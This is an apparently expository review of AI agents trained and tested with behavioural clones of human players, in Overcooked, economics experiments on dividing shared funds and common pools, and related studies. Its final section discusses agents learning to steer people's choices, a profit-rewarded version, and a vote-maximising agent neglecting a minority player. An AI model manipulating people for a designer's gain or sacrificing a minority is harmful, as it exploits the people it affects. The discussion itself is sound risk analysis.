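The speed of the game may also have affected the recordings. In *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) report that 58% of the actions in the human dataset are "do nothing". Like Yang and colleagues, they suspect that the game ran too fast. A clone trained on these recordings learns to stay still most of the time.

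Carroll's team kept the "stay" action among the clone's options and relied on a rule to free the clone when it got stuck. According to Mahlau and colleagues, the agent PECAN's developers removed the action in 2023, and Mahlau's team did the same.

Removing the action changes the test partner a great deal. If p(b) is the clone's original probability for action b, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to one, the new probability is

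p′(b) = p(b) / (1 − p(stay))

Suppose the clone stays put with probability 0.58 and moves up with probability 0.21. Once the clone can no longer stay put, it moves up with probability 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5. Every other action also becomes about 2.4 times as likely. The clone can then wait for a soup or let its partner pass only by choosing an action that has no effect.

Neither version of the clone is clearly right. A clone that hesitates as often as the recorded players is faithful to the data, but may misrepresent how people would play at a comfortable speed. A clone that never chooses to wait is more active, but people sometimes wait on purpose. Scores with the two versions aren't comparable, even if papers call both a human clone.

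The rules also differ between versions of the game. Mahlau's team found that a newer release of Overcooked is much harder to learn because players can start cooking before all the ingredients are in the pot, which produces a worthless soup. To compare their agent, Albatross, with PECAN, they therefore used the same rules and the same kind of altered clone as the PECAN team.

Albatross estimates how competent its partner is. It assumes that the partner chooses action b with a probability proportional to exp(τ·u(b)), where u(b) is the action's expected return. A partner with τ at 0 acts at random, and higher values mean fewer mistakes. The estimate of τ settles after 10 to 30 timesteps. Albatross relies on the partner to do its share if the estimate is high, and does more of the work itself if it is low.

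With the altered clone, Albatross scored 37.6% more than PECAN on average. The researchers did not test it with people, so this figure is weak evidence of how large its advantage would be with them. Albatross could be useful for people of different skill levels, but a single number isn't enough to tell a beginner from an expert with unusual preferences. The researchers did test it in six pairings with scripted partners that had fixed habits, such as covering the counters with onions. Albatross had a higher average score than HSP in five, though sometimes only slightly.

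### Why the test favours behavioural cloning play

The training clone and the held-out clone may share mistakes, because they usually use the same type of model and learn from the same pool of people.

A BCP agent can learn to exploit mistakes that its training and test clones share. Suppose one plan delivers ten soups with either clone but only six with people, because it relies on a habit that only the clones have. Another plan delivers nine soups with anyone. Training with one clone leads the agent to choose the first plan, and testing with the other appears to confirm that choice. An agent trained without clones has no particular reason to choose the first plan, so it might score lower than the BCP agent in the simulated test but higher with people.

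For this reason, Liang and colleagues decided not to rely on held-out clones to judge agents that had trained with a human clone. They still published the scores, which are good evidence of the problem. When paired with a held-out clone on Counter Circuit, their combined agent learned faster than BCP but did not reach a higher score, yet it scored 70% more than BCP when paired with people.

This makes FCP's win with the held-out clone in 2021 more notable, because the test should have favoured BCP. BCP's advantage may have been smaller than usual, since the two clones learned from so little data that they probably differed a good deal by chance. FCP also won with people, so in this case testing with the clone ranked the two agents correctly.

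### How often clones and people agree

Several studies tested the same methods with both clones and people:

| Methods compared | With test clones | With people |
|---|---|---|
| BCP and self-play, 2019 | BCP ahead | BCP ahead, by less |
| FCP and BCP, 2021 | FCP ahead | FCP ahead |
| HSP and MEP on Counter Circuit, 2023 | About level | HSP ahead |
| Combined agent and BCP on Counter Circuit, 2024 | About level | Combined agent ahead by 70% |
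| CECP and other agents trained without human data, 2026 | CECP ahead | CECP ahead |

The same agent did better with both clones and people in three of the five comparisons. In the other two, a difference that appeared with people did not appear with clones. The order never reversed completely, so a clear win with a clone is some evidence of a win with people, but a tie with a clone is poor evidence that two agents are equally good.

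This sample is too small to estimate how often results with clones are misleading. It probably also overstates the agreement, because researchers are more likely to publish a new method if it does well in both tests. A better check would score many agents with both kinds of partner and measure how closely the two rankings match. With six agents, as in Zhang's study with people, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the .05 level.

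### Clones as test partners in 2026

Researchers still use clones as test partners, even when they no longer train agents with them. Zhang and colleagues tested CECP with clones before recruiting people. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* trains its agent with a population of self-play partners, then tests it with a clone on the five standard layouts and with human participants. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains with deliberately imperfect simulated partners and also tests with both a clone and people. Its 40 human participants played one-minute games.

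In that last study, the agents scored lower with people than with other agents, which the researchers attribute to the participants' varying experience with Overcooked. They also counted collisions per delivery and asked participants to rate how smoothly they worked with each agent. These measures can reveal an agent that scores well only because people keep out of its way.

If none of the agents has trained with a clone, BCP's advantage in the test disappears, but the clone still behaves in a narrow range of ways and cannot adapt. Human data can also influence such agents indirectly, through design choices. Yu's team used the 2019 clones to check these choices for HSP. On Counter Circuit, leaving out the MEP partners lowered the score from 107 to between 94 and 100, and keeping near-duplicate partners lowered it to between 80 and 89. The team recommended its final mix of partners partly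 because of these results.

HSP needs no human data for training, but its developers used a human model to judge its design. Researchers who choose between designs by their scores with a clone can end up favouring agents that suit that clone's mistakes, much as BCP does. A final test with people who played no part in the design would expose this.

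## Cloned humans as training partners outside Overcooked

Results in Hanabi show that behavioural cloning play (BCP) can work outside Overcooked when there are many recorded games. Economics experiments are another good place to try it because a player makes one decision per round, usually how much money to give or keep, and researchers can recruit thousands of players online.

In two such studies, an agent learned to divide money or resources among models of human players, then did the same for new groups of real people. The procedure is the same as in BCP, except that the agent acts as a referee rather than a fellow player, and the players' interests partly conflict.

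### Dividing a shared fund

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a four-player investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player receives ten coins and the other three receive the same number as one another, between two and ten depending on the group. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60% before a referee divides it among the players.

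If the referee always divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, although the group as a whole gains 0.6. Contributions then tend to fall from round to round. Paying all players 1.6 times their own contribution removes the temptation to hold back, but leaves the poorer players poor. A third rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins that they put in:

yᵢ = 1.6 · C · ρᵢ / P

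Here yᵢ is player i's payout, ρᵢ is the fraction of their coins they contributed, C is the total of all contributions and P is the sum of the four fractions. If players with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins all contribute all their coins, each gets 6.4 coins back. The rich player loses 3.6 coins by taking part, and rich players in the experiment held back under this rule.

The researchers wanted an agent to find a division that players would vote for. They trained their clones on records of about 4,000 people playing pilot games. In each round, a clone receives all four players' coins, contributions and payouts, and assigns a probability to each possible next contribution, from 0 to 10 coins. Unlike the 2019 Overcooked clones, it has a memory, so it can respond to how the referee treated it earlier in the game.

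A simpler model determined how the clones voted. In the pilot games, people's votes had depended mostly on how much they got back relative to the coins they had been given, so the researchers made a clone more likely to vote for a referee the more it had received relative to its own coins. They chose the strength of this effect themselves and report similar results for a wide range of values.

During training, the agent refereed one set of simulated games and a rival referee applied the third rule in another. The clones voted for one of the two referees, and the agent's reward was the number of votes it won. Training ran for 10,000 updates with 2,048 votes each, or about 20 million votes, far more than anyone could collect from people. The researchers then tested the agent with people, added the new recordings to the data and repeated the process. Carroll's team had proposed the same loop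 for Overcooked but never tested it.

In the final tests, new groups played ten rounds under the agent and ten under a rival, then voted on which should run a last block of paid rounds.

| Rival referee | Share of votes for the agent |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66% |
| Payout in proportion to contribution | 61% |
| Payout in proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| Agent trained with self-interested simulated players | 57% |
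| People trained as referees | 62% |

The agent won every comparison, but its win over the third rule was narrow, with 47% of the votes in the most unequal groups. The paper gives 2,508 participants for the first three comparisons, but the votes it reports add up to 3,260, so the two figures can't cover the same games. The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

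The agent's policy is close to the third rule, except that players who contribute less than about half of their coins get almost nothing back. The human referees responded less to what players contributed, and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of their few coins.

#### The same agent without human data

The fourth rival is the most relevant to the dispute over human data. Koster and colleagues trained it like the main agent, except that its simulated players had learned to maximise their own winnings instead of copying people. They cite Strouse's paper as a reason to think that such players might be enough.

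The rival agent learned to pay out mainly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players. Of the 736 people who played under both agents, 57% preferred the agent trained with cloned players.

When all four players received the same number of coins, the two agents behaved almost identically and split the vote. In the other groups, the agent trained with clones won about 60% of the votes. Human data therefore helped only where real people responded to unequal treatment differently from self-interested players.

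This comparison is cleaner than any of the Overcooked user studies because only the simulated players differed, and it is good evidence that human data can matter. But the self-interested players are closer to self-play than to fictitious co-play (FCP). A more varied population, including some players who stop contributing when a referee treats them badly, might have taught the agent the same thing without any recordings, but the experiment did not include one.

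### Keeping a common pool from running out

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues studied a game in which early decisions affect what is left for later, unlike the investment game, where every round starts with new coins. Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the agent hands out some or all of the pool. The players keep part of what they receive and return the rest, which grows by 40%. Once the pool is empty, it can't recover.

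If the agent hands out the whole pool, the players must return at least 1/1.4 of it, or 71%, to keep the pool from shrinking. Each player would earn more in the short run by returning less.

The simplest policies mix equal shares with shares in proportion to what each player returned in the last round:

eᵢ = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

Here eᵢ is the amount player i receives, R is the size of the pool and cᵢ is the amount player i returned in the previous round. With equal shares (w = 1), players could free-ride on the others, and the pool usually collapsed. With proportional shares (w = 0), a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so had nothing to return and was permanently excluded. Often a single player ended up with the whole pool.

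The researchers trained clones that had a memory on 537 games, which contain at most about 86,000 decisions. An early version of the agent had managed the pool in 234 of these games, so the clones had already learned from people's reactions to something like the finished agent. The researchers chose four saved versions of the clone as partners for the final agent. They selected them for producing high earnings under the simple policies and low earnings when the pool was divided at random, not only for predicting people well. The agent's reward was the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds.

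The first test involved 160 new groups, 40 for each policy. Players under the agent kept about 150% more than players under proportional shares, the best of the simple policies (p = .001). They also ended up more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. More than a third of the groups under the agent still had all four players at the end, compared with none under proportional shares.

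When the pool was low, the agent gave more to the players who returned the most, and it divided the pool more equally as the pool filled. It cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then drew them back in with a generous offer.

#### How well the clones predicted people

The agent showed little sign of having learned to exploit errors in the clones. For all four policies, games between clones closely matched games between people in total earnings, inequality, the number of players still taking part and how long the pool lasted.

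A later experiment tested the clones on a policy they had no data for. The researchers had condensed the agent's behaviour into a simple formula, in which the weight on equal shares depends on the size of the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

Shares are equal when the pool is full, but w falls to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so the policy is almost proportional unless the pool is nearly full. The clones predicted that this formula would do about as well as the agent, and a test with 40 new groups for each policy confirmed it. Groups earned similar amounts under the formula and the agent, and more under both than under proportional shares. The formula also produced less inequality than the agent or proportional shares.

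This is impressive, but the formula partly resembled what the clones were trained on. In any single round, it divides the pool as some fixed value of w would have, and the training data included many such values. The comparison also uses group totals, so it doesn't show that the clones could predict what a particular person would do next.

The task probably explains much of the clones' success. A player chooses one number per round after seeing a few others, whereas an Overcooked player must move around a kitchen that can look slightly different every time. It may also have helped that the clones had a memory and that their data included games with an early agent. Nobody varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

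#### Whether a second round helped

Koster and colleagues then fitted new clones to all 990 games collected by then and trained a second agent. This agent earned more than the formula in a comparison with 80 groups for each policy (p < .05), but again with more inequality.

The extra recordings may have helped, but it's not possible to tell from this experiment. The first agent had only tied with the formula, but the second agent's test had twice as many groups, so it could detect a smaller difference. The report of the study gives no direct comparison of the two agents with people. The researchers had also enlarged the clones' networks and changed the size of the agent's memory, and either change could have affected the result.

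A final experiment gives better evidence about how people adapt. Eighty groups each played three games in a row under either the second agent or proportional shares. From the first game to the third, earnings rose under the agent (p = .005) and fell under proportional shares (p = .016). The agent's advantage therefore did not come from people's inexperience. In Overcooked, by contrast, Carroll's team suspected that people's ability to adapt had narrowed the gap between good and bad agents.

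People still liked the formula better than the second agent. They rated the formula fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because the instructions explained how the formula worked but gave only the agent's goal. Even so, people may not choose an agent that raises their earnings.

Recordings on this scale cost much more than the 2021 Overcooked recordings, which were estimated to cost around $100. Players in the 2025 study earned about £15 an hour for sessions of 15 to 35 minutes. At 25 minutes each, paying the 2,148 people in the first 537 games would have cost about £13,400. Participants in the 2022 study earned up to £8, so the pilot data may have cost as much as £32,000 if pilot participants were paid the same. Neither economics study reports how well an agent would have done with a tenth of the data.

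### Extracting rules from recordings

Researchers can also use recordings of people without building a training partner from them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* that imitation misses what makes people good at coordinating, and that a designer should work out the underlying norms and give them to the agent directly.

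In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car at a crossing, and both can only speed up or slow down. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for every change of speed. The first to cross gets another 50. In a collision, the driver ends up with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

The researchers recorded 3,456 games between pairs drawn from 96 people and compared the smooth crossings with the bad ones. In the smooth ones, it was clear early who would go first, one player claimed priority while the other gave way, and the player with the better position or speed usually went ahead. They added these three principles to the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions.

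Twenty-four new people then played with this network and with three others that copied the same model under different instructions. Counting both players' points, the version given the three principles earned nearly four times as many as the version given only a description of the task, and 43% more than pairs of people had. Much of the gain over the basic version probably came from avoiding crashes, because a version told simply to put safety first came within about 11% of the best score.

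The study also included four imitators trained on the human recordings. None matched the network with the three principles, and Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. The imitators played only against other programs, however, not against people. The result is evidence against using a clone as the agent, but the study did not train any agent by reinforcement learning with an imitator as its partner, so it leaves open whether a clone would be useful for training.

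The imitator trained only on the smoothest games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, apparently because it never learned how people recover from a bad start. Carroll's team removed the weakest games before fitting their clones, and Hanabi researchers often use recordings of experts. A clone built from such data may behave strangely when an agent makes a mistake. This matters for BCP because agents make most of their mistakes early in training, when they depend on the clone's reactions to learn.

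### People who practise with a clone

A clone could also help to train people. Firefighters and sports teams need to practise together, but getting everyone in one place is difficult. Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, tested whether a person could practise with a simulated teammate and then work well with a real one.

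The study used a variant of Overcooked that is closer to ordinary teamwork, because the players have different jobs and information. A waiter knows what the customers want and recommends dishes, and a chef knows which ingredients are left and cooks. New waiters practised with a human chef, a clone, a rule-based chef or nobody, and then played with a human chef they had not met.

The clone learned from the games of 14 people. It decided only which dish to make for which customer, and a planning program moved the chef around the kitchen, so the clone didn't have to imitate every step. The 14 people had played both roles, so when they acted as chef they already knew what the waiter knew. A chef working with a separate waiter wouldn't know this, and Chang and colleagues warn that the difference may have hurt the clone's performance.

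The type of practice had no significant effect on how well the waiters did afterwards. People who had not practised at all did not do significantly worse either. Since the study did not detect a benefit from practising with a human, it can't show whether a clone provides the same benefit. The waiters rated both simulated chefs well below human ones, and about equally low, even though one performed much better than the other.

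### The same method with a different reward

Nothing in the training procedure requires the agent to help the people it has learned about. Its objective has the form

J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

where sₜ is the situation, aₜ is what the agent does, bₜ is what the clones do in response, and R is whatever the designer wants more of. In the two economics studies, R was votes in one and the players' total earnings in the other. A company that managed a common pool could set R to its own profit. It could keep the clones, the simulator and the learning algorithm as they were.

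In the 2025 study, the agent's offers predicted how much players would return better than players' earlier returns predicted its offers. Koster and colleagues take this to mean that the agent coaxed people into returning more, and that the influence ran mainly from the agent to the players. The agent was rewarded for the players' earnings and used that influence to keep the pool full, but if it were rewarded for profit, it could learn which small acts of generosity bring in the most money. Nobody ran that version, but the test with real groups shows that a policy learned entirely on clones can change what people do.

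Researchers knew of this possibility before either study. Besides Carroll's work, the 2022 paper builds on *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, a 2020 paper by Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan. Hong's Overcooked agent discovered a harmless form of steering in recordings. It blocked the onions until its partner switched to tomatoes.

A reward that sounds fair can also lead an agent to treat some players badly. An agent that maximises votes needs only a majority, and the one trained with self-interested players neglected the rich player to get it. This failed because real people could stop contributing. The policy might succeed where people cannot stop. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest adding protection for minorities to the agent's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments.

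The concern extends beyond games if similar methods come to shape real institutions. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of machine learning to design auctions and tax policies. People affected by an auction or a tax can rarely leave as easily as a volunteer in an online experiment.

Withholding memory from an agent limits how closely it can steer individual players. The 2022 agent had no memory and saw only the current round, so it could not keep a record of any one player. This also made its policy simple enough to draw as a two-dimensional chart. The 2025 agent had a memory, but a version trained without one performed almost as well with people.
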